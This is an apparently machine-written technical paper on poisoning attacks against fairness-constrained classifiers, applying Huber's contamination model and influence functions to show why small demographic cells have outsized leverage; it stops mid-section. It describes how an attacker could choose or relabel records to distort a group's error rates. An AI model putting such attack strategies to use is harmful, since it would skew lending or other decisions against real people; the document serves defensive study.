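# Does Robust Statistics Predict Which Groups Are Most Exposed When Fairness-Constrained Classifiers Are Poisoned?

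## Poisoned training data, group fairness and the question of exposure

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants to approve or refuse. A fairness constraint is a training rule that requires the classifier's error rates or approval rates to be equal across demographic groups. In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with the examples the classifier learns from. Researchers began to study these subjects together around 2020. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that poisoning lowered the accuracy of fairness-constrained classifiers much more than that of unconstrained ones when the attackers were equally capable. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) then proved in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that on some learning problems an attacker can make any learning algorithm produce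 an unfair classifier, and that the excess unfairness grows as the smaller group becomes rarer.

Peter Huber and Frank Hampel built much of robust statistics in the 1960s and 1970s to work out how far a few bad observations can move an estimate. A group's error rate is also an estimate, so the theory should predict which groups are most easily affected by poisoned data. No published work appears to have tested that prediction directly.

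### Classifiers and fairness criteria

Take a bank that decides loan applications. For each past borrower it holds some features X (income, payment history), a group A, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A binary classifier h turns the features into a prediction Ŷ of 1 or 0, and the bank lends where Ŷ = 1. To train the classifier, the bank picks a loss function ℓ, a number that is large when a prediction is badly wrong, and searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss over its n records as small as possible:

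minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Every record has the same weight, 1/n, so a group that supplies a tenth of the records supplies a tenth of the terms in the average. The average can therefore be low even if the classifier does badly on that group.

The counts below are invented. They show what a trained classifier might do with 1,000 borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows.

| Group and true outcome | Borrowers | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
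|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, repaid | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| Majority, defaulted | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Minority, repaid | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Minority, defaulted | 60 | 12 | 48 | 20% |

Each row describes a cell, meaning all the people who share both a group and a true label. A cell's share of the clean data is p, which is 0.04 for minority borrowers who repaid. The true positive rate is the approval rate among people who repaid, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among people who defaulted.

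Demographic parity requires equal approval rates whatever the outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The classifier in the table approves 540 of 900 majority borrowers (60%) and 36 of 100 minority borrowers (36%), so it misses equal approval rates by 24 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to requiring equal rates on two grounds. A bank can meet the requirement by approving borrowers who are likely to repay in one group and borrowers who are unlikely to repay in the other, provided the percentages match. The requirement also rules out a perfect classifier when repayment rates differ between groups. Here, a perfect classifier would approve 67% of the majority and 40% of the minority.

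Their alternative conditions on the outcome. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In lending terms, people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The table shows 80% against 60%, a gap of 20 points. Equalized odds is stricter and requires equal false positive rates as well:

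P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rates in the table are equal at 20%, so equalized odds fails only because the true positive rates differ. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) measures a violation by the larger of the two gaps, which is again 20 points.

Eight more approvals among the 40 minority borrowers who repaid would close the whole gap, even though those eight people are less than 1% of the records. Eight more approvals among the 600 majority borrowers who repaid would raise their approval rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

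### Enforcing a criterion

A bank can build the criterion into training. It then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the constraint:

minimise over h: P(h(X) ≠ Y), subject to F(h) being equal across groups

where F is the chosen statistic, such as the true positive rate. In practice the constraint usually has some slack, and a classifier counts as fair if the gap on the training data stays below a small tolerance δ.

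Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, gave a widely used way of solving this problem. Their algorithm attaches a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, to each constraint. It trains a classifier on costs that include these prices, measures which constraints the result violates, raises the prices on those, and trains again. The final product is a mixture of all the classifiers from the successive rounds, with one drawn at random for each prediction. For equalized odds, the cost of approving a person in group a with true label y is

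1{y ≠ 1} + λ(a,y)/p(a,y) − [λ(0,y) + λ(1,y)]/p(y)

The first term is the ordinary cost of a wrong approval, p(a,y) is the share of the training data in the person's cell, and p(y) is the share with the person's label. The algorithm divides each price by a cell's share, so the same price changes the cost more for each member of a small cell. For two groups, Agarwal and colleagues show that the cost adjustments in the two cells with the same label, weighted by cell share, sum to zero. With the table's shares of 0.60 and 0.04, adding one unit to the cost of approving a majority borrower who repaid means subtracting fifteen units from the cost of approving a minority borrower who repaid.

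The other approach adjusts a classifier's outputs after training. Hardt and colleagues estimate the trained classifier's true and false positive rates in each group, then look for a rule that changes some of its decisions so that the rates match with the smallest expected loss. If the classifier produces a score, the rule can be a separate approval threshold for each group. One fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds may need some randomness, such as a coin toss for applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs. If only yes-or-no predictions are available, the rule consists of four probabilities (the chance of approval for each combination of group and original prediction), and a linear programme finds the best ones. The bank must know each applicant's group when it applies this rule, whereas with the method of Agarwal and colleagues it needs that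 information only during training.

Output adjustment can make decisions worse for a group that the classifier served well. Suppose the bank in the table has only yes-or-no predictions and wants equalized odds. Randomising the minority's decisions cannot raise its true positive rate to 80% without also approving many more defaulters. The arrangement with the fewest total errors leaves the minority's decisions unchanged and randomises the majority's until its true positive rate falls to 60%. The bank then refuses another 120 majority borrowers who would have repaid.

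### Data poisoning and two kinds of attack

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines poisoning attacks broadly, as adversarial attacks during the training stage of a machine-learning algorithm. It classifies attackers partly by what they control. Some can insert or modify training examples and also choose their labels. Others control the examples but not the labels, and NIST calls their attacks clean-label poisoning.

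Chang and colleagues studied weaker attackers because a real one might be unable to fabricate loan applications but could still influence which ones enter the training set. In adversarial sampling, the attacker chooses which genuine, correctly labelled examples to add. For example, a loan broker who passes old files to a bank could forward only those of minority borrowers who repaid despite low incomes and thin credit histories. The training examples of minority borrowers who repaid would then include many people who look like defaulters to a classifier. This attacker has less power than NIST's clean-label attacker, who can alter an example's features.

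In adversarial labelling, the attacker chooses genuine examples and may also flip some of their labels. For example, an employee who records loan outcomes could mark some minority borrowers who defaulted as having repaid. The features still describe real people, but the cell for minority borrowers who repaid now includes some who defaulted.

The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the whole training distribution that comes from the attacker. Chang and colleagues use ε for the ratio of poisoned to clean records, so their ε of 0.1 is a contamination fraction of about 0.09, and their 0.2 is about 0.17.

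Attackers also have different goals. The attacks of Chang and colleagues aim to lower accuracy on clean test data, while Chan and Tong's target fairness. Chan and Tong add records whose labels follow group membership, so that an unconstrained classifier learns to favour one group but stays accurate enough overall for the attack to escape notice. In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem among financial institutions that jointly train a default-prediction model without sharing their customers' records. One member trains its part to maximise disparity while keeping its accuracy close to everyone else's. Trivedi and colleagues prove that such a member can exploit an existing scheme for combining the parts fairly, because the scheme gives weight to members whose fairness scores are near the average, and the attacker can aim for such a score. This attack poisons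 the model updates rather than the records, but it again exploits the fairness mechanism.

### Two meanings of "most exposed"

A group can be exposed because poisoning its data has the most effect, or because its members suffer the consequences. Different groups can be exposed in these two ways.

The leverage of a cell is how far a given amount of poison in that cell can move the model. The loss-bearing group is the group whose accuracy on clean data falls because of the poison. Suppose the broker adds two genuine files to the bank's 1,000, both of minority borrowers who repaid but whom the classifier would refuse, and that two extra records are too few to change the underlying classifier. The minority's measured true positive rate drops from 24 in 40 to 24 in 42, or from 60% to about 57%. Output adjustment for equalized odds then lowers the majority's rate to 57% instead of 60%, and the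 bank refuses about 17 more majority borrowers who would have repaid. Decisions about minority borrowers do not change, so the majority bears the whole loss even though the poison went into the minority's cell.

The experiments of Chang and colleagues show the same split. Their most effective attack put most of its poison in the smallest cell, but the majority group lost more accuracy in the fair models. Without a fairness constraint, models trained on the same poisoned data lost more accuracy on the minority group. Which group is most exposed therefore depends on whether "exposed" means receiving the most poison or losing the most accuracy.

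### The hypothesis

The hypothesis under test is that a cell's leverage in a fairness-constrained classifier scales as 1/p, where p is the cell's share of the data. Other things being equal, the same small amount of poison would then move the model twice as far if placed in a cell half the size. The hypothesis is based on the influence function, which is the rate at which an estimate changes when an infinitesimal share of the data moves to one given point. For a group's error rate, this function contains the factor 1/p. The two cells of borrowers who repaid have shares of 0.60 and 0.04, so the smaller would have fifteen times the leverage of the larger.

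That argument starts from the claim that poison shifts the measured error rate of a small cell more than that of a large one, which is close to arithmetic, at least while the poison is small compared with the cell. It then assumes that the trained classifier moves in proportion to that shift. This is a conjecture about how constraints work, and it could be wrong even if the first claim is right.

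Some indirect evidence suggests that giving small groups extra weight makes training more vulnerable to poisoning. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined training methods that try to find minority examples without group labels and then amplify them. The methods could not tell minority examples from poison and amplified both, and in one case the attacker's success rate rose from 0% to over 97%. But these methods impose no equal-error constraint, and the result does not show how fast leverage should grow as a cell shrinks.

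Evidence against the hypothesis would resemble existing results for classifiers without fairness constraints. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, counted how many poisoned points it took to make a linear classifier get at least half of a chosen subpopulation wrong. The subpopulation's size predicted this number poorly. A much better predictor was how much the loss on clean data rose when they replaced the clean model with one that misclassified the subpopulation. Attacks were easier when the rise was small. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on larger image and text models and found that attacks on small subgroups often had no visible effect. Their theory had suggested that smaller subgroups would be easier to attack. If a learner's predictions in a subgroup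 depend only on that subgroup's own examples, an attacker succeeds by flipping more than half of the labels there, which takes fewer flips in a smaller subgroup.

Neither set of experiments refutes the hypothesis, since neither involved a fairness constraint. The hypothesis would fail if constrained classifiers gave the same results, if attackers who were free to choose put their poison in the larger cells, or if leverage grew with shrinking p at a rate clearly different from 1/p, such as 1/√p. If the 1/p pattern were just as strong without the constraint, the prediction would still hold, but the explanation would be undercut, because the constraint is supposed to carry the shift in a measured rate into the model. The hypothesis also assumes "other things being equal", but small groups differ from large ones in their features and in how well the classifier already serves them, and one could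 use those differences to explain away almost any awkward result. The most informative tests would therefore change a cell's size and nothing else.

The hypothesis does not concern which group loses accuracy, so a larger loss in the majority group would not count against it. A small overall loss would not count against it either. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, proved that when the learner may randomise its decisions, the worst-case loss of accuracy is of order ε under demographic parity and of order √ε under equal opportunity, while under equalized odds it can stay large however small ε is. Depending on the bank's fairness criterion, poison can therefore badly distort a small group's measured rates while reducing overall accuracy only slightly.

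## Huber's contamination model and the influence function

The idea that a small cell has leverage of 1/p comes from the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 doctoral thesis. The thesis built on a model of bad data that Peter Huber had published in 1964. Both men were concerned with ordinary mistakes such as misplaced decimal points, but their mathematics does not depend on why a record is wrong, so it applies equally to poisoned records.

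### Huber's model and the minimax question

In Huber's model, the data come from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution, Q is any distribution at all, and ε is the contamination fraction. It is as if someone tossed a biased coin for each record, taking it from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, a bank that collects 1,000 records gets about 100 from Q, give or take 20, and does not know which ones they are. Such error rates are common even without an attacker. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports from several fields and concluded that 5–10% wrong values seemed to be the rule. A spot check of one clinic's medical data had found 8–12%.

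Huber studied the simplest estimation problem, finding the centre of a normal distribution, when some of the data are contaminated. He looked for the minimax estimator, the one with the smallest worst-case error over all permitted Q. The answer depends on whether error is measured by bias or variance. Bias is the distance between the true centre and the value that the estimate approaches as the sample grows, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) recounts Huber's finding that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among estimators that shift along with the data. For variance, he allowed only symmetric contamination, and the best estimator minimised what is now called the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

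Bias is the more serious problem with poisoned data because collecting more records from the same source does not reduce it. Fraiman and colleagues simulated normal samples in which 10% of the points sat four standard deviations from the centre, and used an estimator based on the Huber loss to compute 95% confidence intervals. The share of intervals containing the true centre fell from 91% with 20 observations to 39% with 200, because the larger samples gave narrower intervals around the wrong value.

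### The influence function

Hampel's approach treats an estimator as a function T that takes a whole distribution as its input. The mean, the median, a bank's approval rate and the parameters of a trained classifier all fit this description. If the input is the observed data, with weight 1/n on each record, T gives the usual estimate. If the input is P, T gives the value that the estimate approaches as clean data accumulate. The influence function at a point x is

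IF(x; T, P) = lim as ε → 0 of [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε

where δₓ is the distribution that always produces x. This is a directional derivative. It takes a small step from P towards δₓ and divides the change in T by the size of the step. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional".

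The bank in the earlier invented table approves 576 of its 1,000 borrowers, so its approval rate is 0.576. Suppose the classifier stays fixed and contamination replaces a share ε of the data with borrowers it approves. The rate becomes (1 − ε) × 0.576 + ε, an increase of 0.424ε. If the replacements are borrowers it refuses, the rate falls by 0.576ε. The influence function is therefore 0.424 at every approved borrower and −0.576 at every refused one. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, derives the general rule that when T is the share of the data in a set A, the influence is 1 − P(A) inside the set and −P(A) outside it.

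### Gross-error sensitivity, maximum bias and breakdown

The gross-error sensitivity, written γ*, is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all the points that the contamination may use:

γ* = sup over x of |IF(x; T, P)|

For the approval rate, γ* is 0.576, but this value can change greatly depending on which points the attacker may use. Adversarial sampling allows only genuine records, which may rule out the points with the greatest influence.

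The maximum-bias curve gives the worst shift for contamination of a definite size:

b(ε) = sup over Q of |T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P)|

For the approval rate, b(ε) is exactly 0.576ε, a straight line, whereas for most estimators it is a curve. Statisticians first worked out b(ε) for numerical measurements, and *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) adapts the definition to categorical data, such as group membership and repayment.

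The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which contamination can make the estimate uninformative. For an estimate with no upper or lower limit, this is where b(ε) becomes infinite. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) introduced the term in print. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel explained that a derivative is useful only near the point where it is taken, and that he had wanted a simple indication of how far to trust it. He chose the distance to the nearest place where the estimate goes to infinity.

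Breakdown is less informative for error rates, which cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. For bounded estimates, Nagy suggests using the contamination that drives the estimate to the edge of its range. By that standard the bank's approval rate breaks down only at ε = 1, when no clean data remain. Yet an ε of only 0.087 shifts the rate by 5 percentage points, which could easily matter to a lender. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, object more generally that the classical breakdown point is too pessimistic because it considers only the most extreme outcome. They propose using the smallest fraction of records that someone would have to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. They also calculate the largest shift that changes to m records can cause, which gives a version of the maximum-bias curve for a particular data set.

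Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, say that the breakdown point has worked best for location, scale and regression problems. A group's error rate is none of these, so the slope and shape of the maximum-bias curve are better guides here. The slope alone is not enough. Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, cite earlier work that found a class of estimators with the same influence function but strikingly different robustness.

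### Why the worst bias is about ε times the sensitivity

Contamination can be spread over many points. If T is differentiable at P, a small step towards Q changes T by roughly the average influence of the points in Q:

T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P) = ε ∫ IF(x; T, P) dQ(x) + R(ε, Q)

The remainder R(ε, Q) is whatever the linear approximation misses. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the integral lies between −γ* and γ*. Contamination concentrated at the point with the largest absolute influence reaches one of these limits. If no single point has the largest influence, contamination can still come as close to the limit as one likes. The worst case of the linear term is therefore exactly εγ*, and the true worst case differs from it by no more than the largest remainder:

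|b(ε) − εγ*| ≤ sup over Q of |R(ε, Q)|

If the right-hand side shrinks faster than ε, then b(ε) ≈ εγ* for small ε. The gross-error sensitivity γ* is therefore the slope of the maximum-bias curve b(ε) at zero, as Fraiman and colleagues describe it. This result holds under three conditions.

**Differentiability.** The influence function describes only the effect of moving the distribution a small step towards a single point. The argument also requires the effect of moving towards a mixture of points to be the average of their separate effects. An estimator can have an influence function at every point without meeting this requirement.

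The linear approximation works only if its remainder is small for every Q at once. The square of the mean can fail this condition. Suppose the clean mean is 0 and a share ε of the data moves to x. The mean becomes εx and its square becomes ε²x². Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero gives an influence of zero at every x, so γ* = 0 and the linear approximation predicts no bias. But at any fixed ε, an attacker can make ε²x² as large as desired by choosing a large enough x. If no record can lie further than K from zero, the remainder is at most ε²K² and the approximation works again. Nagy ranks three types of derivative by this kind of uniformity. A Gâteaux derivative needs the remainder to vanish along each direction separately, a Hadamard derivative uniformly over compact sets of directions, and a Fréchet derivative uniformly over bounded sets.

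The maximum-bias curve compares distributions, but a bank has a finite set of records. If Q is fixed in advance and the records are drawn independently, a large sample closely resembles (1 − ε)P + εQ, so the curve applies to the bank's data. An attacker who first sees the clean records can exploit chance patterns in them and may do more damage.

### The mean and the median

Let P be the standard normal distribution. The mean has influence x at the point x, so its gross-error sensitivity is infinite. Contamination at any fraction ε > 0 can bias the mean without limit, so its breakdown point is 0.

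For the median, only the side on which the contamination falls matters. Suppose it all lies far to the right. The new median b must have half the total mass on its left, and all of that mass is clean:

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, so b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ gives its quantiles. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) derives this formula and notes that one-sided contamination is the worst case. As ε approaches 1/2, the quantile goes to infinity, so the median has a breakdown point of 1/2.

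When a small share ε is added on the right, the median moves past about ε/2 of the clean mass to restore the balance. The normal density at the centre is 0.399, so the median moves by about (ε/2)/0.399 = 1.253ε, which gives a slope of 1.253 at ε = 0. The median's influence function is therefore +1.253 to the right of the centre and −1.253 to the left, and its gross-error sensitivity is √(π/2) ≈ 1.253.

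The values below are calculated from these two formulas.

| ε | Exact maximum bias of the median | Linear approximation, 1.253ε | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0127 | 0.0125 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.125 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.319 | 0.251 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.566 | 0.376 | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.967 | 0.501 | 48% |

At small ε, the linear approximation falls short mostly because contamination also reduces the weight of the clean data. Dividing the approximation by 1 − ε corrects for this and gives 0.139 at ε = 0.1, almost the exact value. At ε = 0.3, the same correction gives 0.537, which is still too low because the median has moved to where the clean data are sparser.

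In his 2005 discussion, Hampel gave the rule of thumb that linear extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. "Very accurate" is generous for the median, where the linear approximation is 13% too low at a quarter of the breakdown point (0.125) and 27% too low at half (0.25).

The median also shows that a uniformly small remainder is sufficient but not necessary for the result. With 10% contamination at 0.01, just to the right of the centre, the linear approximation predicts a shift of 0.125, but the median moves only to 0.01, because at least half of the mass already lies at or below that point. However small ε is, contamination close enough to the centre produces this kind of error. The error does not affect the worst case, since the median moves less than predicted.

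The same contrast between the two estimators can appear in real data. Hampel's 1973 survey reanalysed a well-known set of ten differences in extra sleep between two drugs. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. Removing the 4.6 lowers the mean from 1.58 to 1.24, but the median is 1.3 with or without that value. The median is less precise when the data are clean, however, and in a large normal sample its variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean.

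Huber's result that no estimator of this kind has a smaller worst-case bias than the median has a short proof. We write b for the median's maximum bias at a given ε. To the left of b, we keep the clean density multiplied by 1 − ε, and we replace everything to the right with the mirror image of the left side. The result is symmetric about b, and it is a permitted contamination of P because the mirror image is never lower than the scaled clean density. The same construction on the other side gives a distribution symmetric about −b. The two distributions have the same shape and lie 2b apart, so an estimator that shifts along with the data must give estimates that differ by 2b. The true centre is 0 in both cases, so at least one estimate must be wrong by b or more. The poisoned data contain no obvious outliers, and even unlimited records would not reveal the true centre.

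### The influence function of a trained classifier

Training without a fairness constraint chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss. If the loss ℓ is smooth, its average gradient on the clean data is zero at the best parameters θ*. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Now move a share ε of the data to a record z. The new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

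(1 − ε) E_P[∇ℓ(θ(ε); Z)] + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε); z) = 0

Here Z is a record drawn from the clean distribution and E_P is the average over such records. Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to zero leaves

H × (rate of change of θ) + ∇ℓ(θ*; z) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average clean loss. Solving for the rate of change gives the influence function:

IF(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*; z)

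*A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) gives the same formula in slightly different notation, along with the general expansion behind it. The derivation requires an invertible Hessian and a minimum that moves smoothly as the data change, conditions that neural networks often violate.

In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a predicted probability, the gradient for the added record is the predicted probability minus the true label, multiplied by the record's features. It is large when the predicted probability is far from the label and the record has extreme feature values. The influence function has a minus sign because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the added record.

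The Hessian is computed from the clean data and measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from θ*. The inverse Hessian is small in directions where the loss rises steeply, so a given gradient moves the parameters much less there than in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

A small group can make the loss flat in some directions. Suppose the bank predicts repayment from group membership alone, using logistic regression with a separate parameter for each group. In the invented table, 40 of the 100 minority borrowers repaid, so the model gives every minority borrower a 40% chance of repaying. Adding a minority borrower who repaid produces a gradient of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The second derivative for the minority's parameter is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024, where 0.1 is the minority's share of the data. The influence is 0.6/0.024 = 25, which is one divided by the cell's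 share of the data, 0.04. The same calculation for a majority borrower who repaid gives 1/0.60, or about 1.67. A borrower added to the smaller cell therefore has fifteen times the influence on their own group's parameter, even without a fairness constraint.

If the bank instead uses a single parameter for everyone, the model predicts a 64% chance of repayment for all borrowers. Adding a borrower who repaid then has an influence of 0.36/(0.64 × 0.36) ≈ 1.56, whichever group the borrower belongs to. In unconstrained training, a small cell's leverage therefore depends on how far the model fits that group separately. Most real classifiers fall between these two cases because they share some parameters across groups but also have features that are more common in one group than another.

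The example with separate parameters also shows when the linear approximation stops being useful. When ε = 0.01 and all the contamination is in the cell of minority borrowers who repaid, the formula predicts that the minority's parameter will rise by 0.25, and the exact increase is 0.225. When ε = 0.05, it predicts 1.25, but the exact increase is 0.84. The median's linear approximation was only 5% off at that level of contamination. The error is larger here because the poison outweighs the clean records in the cell, whose share is 0.04.

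## How contamination shifts a group's measured error rates

Poisoned data can shift a group's measured error rate by changing the classifier, which then makes different decisions. It can also change the records used to measure the rate, which shifts the rate even if the classifier stays the same.

Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, estimated how much each training record contributes to a fairness gap. They measured the gap on separate validation data, so a training record could affect it only by changing the classifier's parameters. This effect can be large. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, they cut the demographic-parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 by cancelling the influence of the most harmful training records.

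A bank that enforces a fairness constraint during training usually measures each group's error rates on the training data, so poisoned data change the measured rates directly. Holding the classifier h fixed isolates this effect.

### The influence function of a cell's rate

Let F be the share of a cell's members whom the classifier approves:

F = P(h(X) = 1 | cell) = a/p

Here p is the cell's share of the clean data, and a is the share of the clean data that is both in the cell and approved. F is the true positive rate if the cell's members repaid and the false positive rate if they defaulted. The same algebra applies to demographic parity, with the whole group in place of the cell.

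Now move an infinitesimal share of the data to a single record z. Both a and p change, at rates a′ and p′, and the quotient rule gives

IF(z) = (a′ − F p′)/p

There are three places where z can fall.

| Record z | a′ | p′ | Influence on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the cell | −a | −p | 0 |
| In the cell, approved | 1 − a | 1 − p | (1 − F)/p |
| In the cell, refused | −a | 1 − p | −F/p |

A record outside the cell has no influence because it dilutes a and p in the same proportion. Inside the cell, the influence is (h(x) − F)/p. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) gives the same expression for yes-or-no decisions. It focuses mainly on the case where the probability of a good outcome must be estimated from the data, which adds a term to the influence function. That term disappears when the model is fixed.

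The gross-error sensitivity is the larger of the two non-zero values:

γ* = max(F, 1 − F)/p

The numerator lies between 1/2 and 1, so most of the variation between cells comes from the cell share p. In the invented bank table, the sensitivity is 0.6/0.04 = 15 for minority borrowers who repaid and 0.8/0.60 = 1.33 for majority borrowers who repaid, a ratio of about 11. The cell shares alone would give a ratio of 15, but the classifier approves a larger fraction of the majority borrowers, and a rate further from one half can move further.

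### The exact shift

Suppose all the poison enters one cell and the classifier refuses all of it. The clean members of the cell make up (1 − ε)p of the contaminated data, and the classifier still approves a share F of them. The measured rate becomes

(1 − ε)pF / ((1 − ε)p + ε)

which is lower than F by

εF / ((1 − ε)p + ε)

If the classifier approves all the poison instead, the rate rises by the same expression with 1 − F in place of F. No other arrangement does better. With a share e of the data as poison in the cell, and a fraction q of that poison approved, the shift is e(q − F)/((1 − ε)p + e). Its size grows with e, so the attacker should put everything in the cell, and it is largest when q is 0 or 1. The maximum-bias curve is therefore

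b(ε) = max(F, 1 − F) × s, where s = ε / ((1 − ε)p + ε)

The quantity s is the share of the cell's records that are poison. Huber's model holds inside the cell with s in place of ε, so the bias is linear in s, as it was for the bank's overall approval rate. The bias is nonlinear in ε only because s is a nonlinear function of ε. If 1% of a data set is poison and all of it is in a cell with 5% of the clean data, about 17% of that cell's records are poison.

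Blum and colleagues derived a similar bound. Their Proposition 5 says that contamination changes a group's true positive rate by at most ε/((1 − ε)p + ε), which is s itself. Proposition 3 is the same bound for the approval rate, with the group's share in place of the cell's. In the proofs, the numerator starts as the approved poison minus F times all the poison in the cell, and they then replace it with ε. This step discards the factor max(F, 1 − F). Their bound is exact when F is 0 or 1 and twice the true maximum when F is 0.5, but it depends on p in the same way. (The intermediate lines of the proof of Proposition 5 have the group's share where the cell's share belongs. The stated bound is correct.)

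The discarded factor matters for the direction of an attack. Blum and colleagues describe an attacker who raises a true positive rate from 95% to 100% by corrupting a few records. This would be possible if the attacker could choose to overwrite the refused members of the cell. But the paper's proof assumes a mixture in which the clean part of the cell keeps its 95% rate. Even if half of the cell's records are poison, the measured rate then rises only to 97.5%, while the same amount of poison could lower it to 47.5%.

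These formulas describe distributions, but a bank has a finite set of records and chooses its classifier after the poison has arrived. Konstantinov and Lampert proved a version for that situation. Under demographic parity, with P₀ as the smaller group's share, the shifts in the two groups' measured rates add up to less than 2ε/(P₀/3 + ε) with high probability. For P₀ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.75, much looser than the 0.17 that Proposition 3 gives for the smaller group alone. But it holds even when the attacker has seen the data. It also holds for every classifier at once, because the share of a group's records that are poison depends on counts of records and not on what the classifier does with them. At 95% confidence the bound needs about 4,900 records. They also proved lower bounds of order ε/p, so no learner can avoid the dependence on p in the worst case.

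### A 5% cell and a 30% cell

The formulas give the values below for two cells that differ only in size. In each case, all the poison enters the cell, and the classifier approves 60% of the clean members and refuses the poison.

| ε | 5% cell: exact fall | 5% cell: linear, εF/p | 5% cell: Blum bound | 30% cell: exact fall | 30% cell: linear, εF/p | 30% cell: Blum bound | Ratio of exact falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
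| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.12 | 0.168 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.308 | 0.60 | 0.513 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.149 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.414 | 1.20 | 0.690 | 0.162 | 0.20 | 0.270 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 2.40 | 0.833 | 0.273 | 0.40 | 0.455 | 1.8 |

At ε = 0.01 the influence function is fairly accurate for the small cell, predicting a fall of 12 percentage points against a true fall of 10, and almost exact for the large cell. At ε = 0.1 it predicts that the small cell's rate will fall by 1.2, which is impossible for a rate of 0.6. The linear approximation overestimates the fall by a factor of 1 + ε(1 − p)/p, so it is reliable only while ε is much smaller than p. For the median, by contrast, bias grows faster than the linear approximation predicts.

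For cells with the same F, the influence function ranks the shifts correctly even where it gets their sizes badly wrong. The smaller cell always shifts more, since p appears only in the denominator, but the ratio between the two cells' shifts falls from the predicted 6 to 1.8 at ε = 0.2. If the cells also differ in F, the ranking can reverse. A 5% cell with F = 0.5 shifts more than a 30% cell with F = 0.9 only until ε reaches about 0.21. Beyond that, the larger cell shifts more because its rate has further to fall.

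Saturation also changes which poisoned records do the most damage. Suppose an attacker wants to widen the gap between the bank's true positive rates, which are 80% for the majority and 60% for the minority. At first, the attacker widens it most by making every poisoned record a refused minority borrower who repaid. Once ε passes about 0.19, that cell contains so much poison that the gap widens more if some of the further records are approved majority borrowers who repaid.

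Small cells also have noisier rates when the data are clean, which might hide the effect of poison. The variance of the influence function gives the standard error of a cell's rate, which is √(F(1 − F)/(np)) in a sample of n records. In Rudoler and colleagues' analysis of Adult, the 95% confidence interval for the equal-opportunity gap between men and women runs from 0.082 to 0.162. This is four times as wide as the interval for the demographic-parity gap, which is calculated from everyone rather than only the high earners.

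However, as a cell shrinks, the bias from a small amount of poison grows as 1/p, faster than the noise, which grows as 1/√p. With 1,000 records and F = 0.6, the standard error is 0.069 in the 5% cell and 0.028 in the 30% cell. Contamination of 1% can shift the rate by 0.101 in the 5% cell, well above the standard error, but by only 0.020 in the 30% cell, which is below it. The same attack could therefore be detectable in the smaller cell but hidden by noise in the larger one.

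### When poison outweighs the clean records in a cell

The poison in a cell equals the clean mass when ε = (1 − ε)p, which gives

ε = p/(1 + p)

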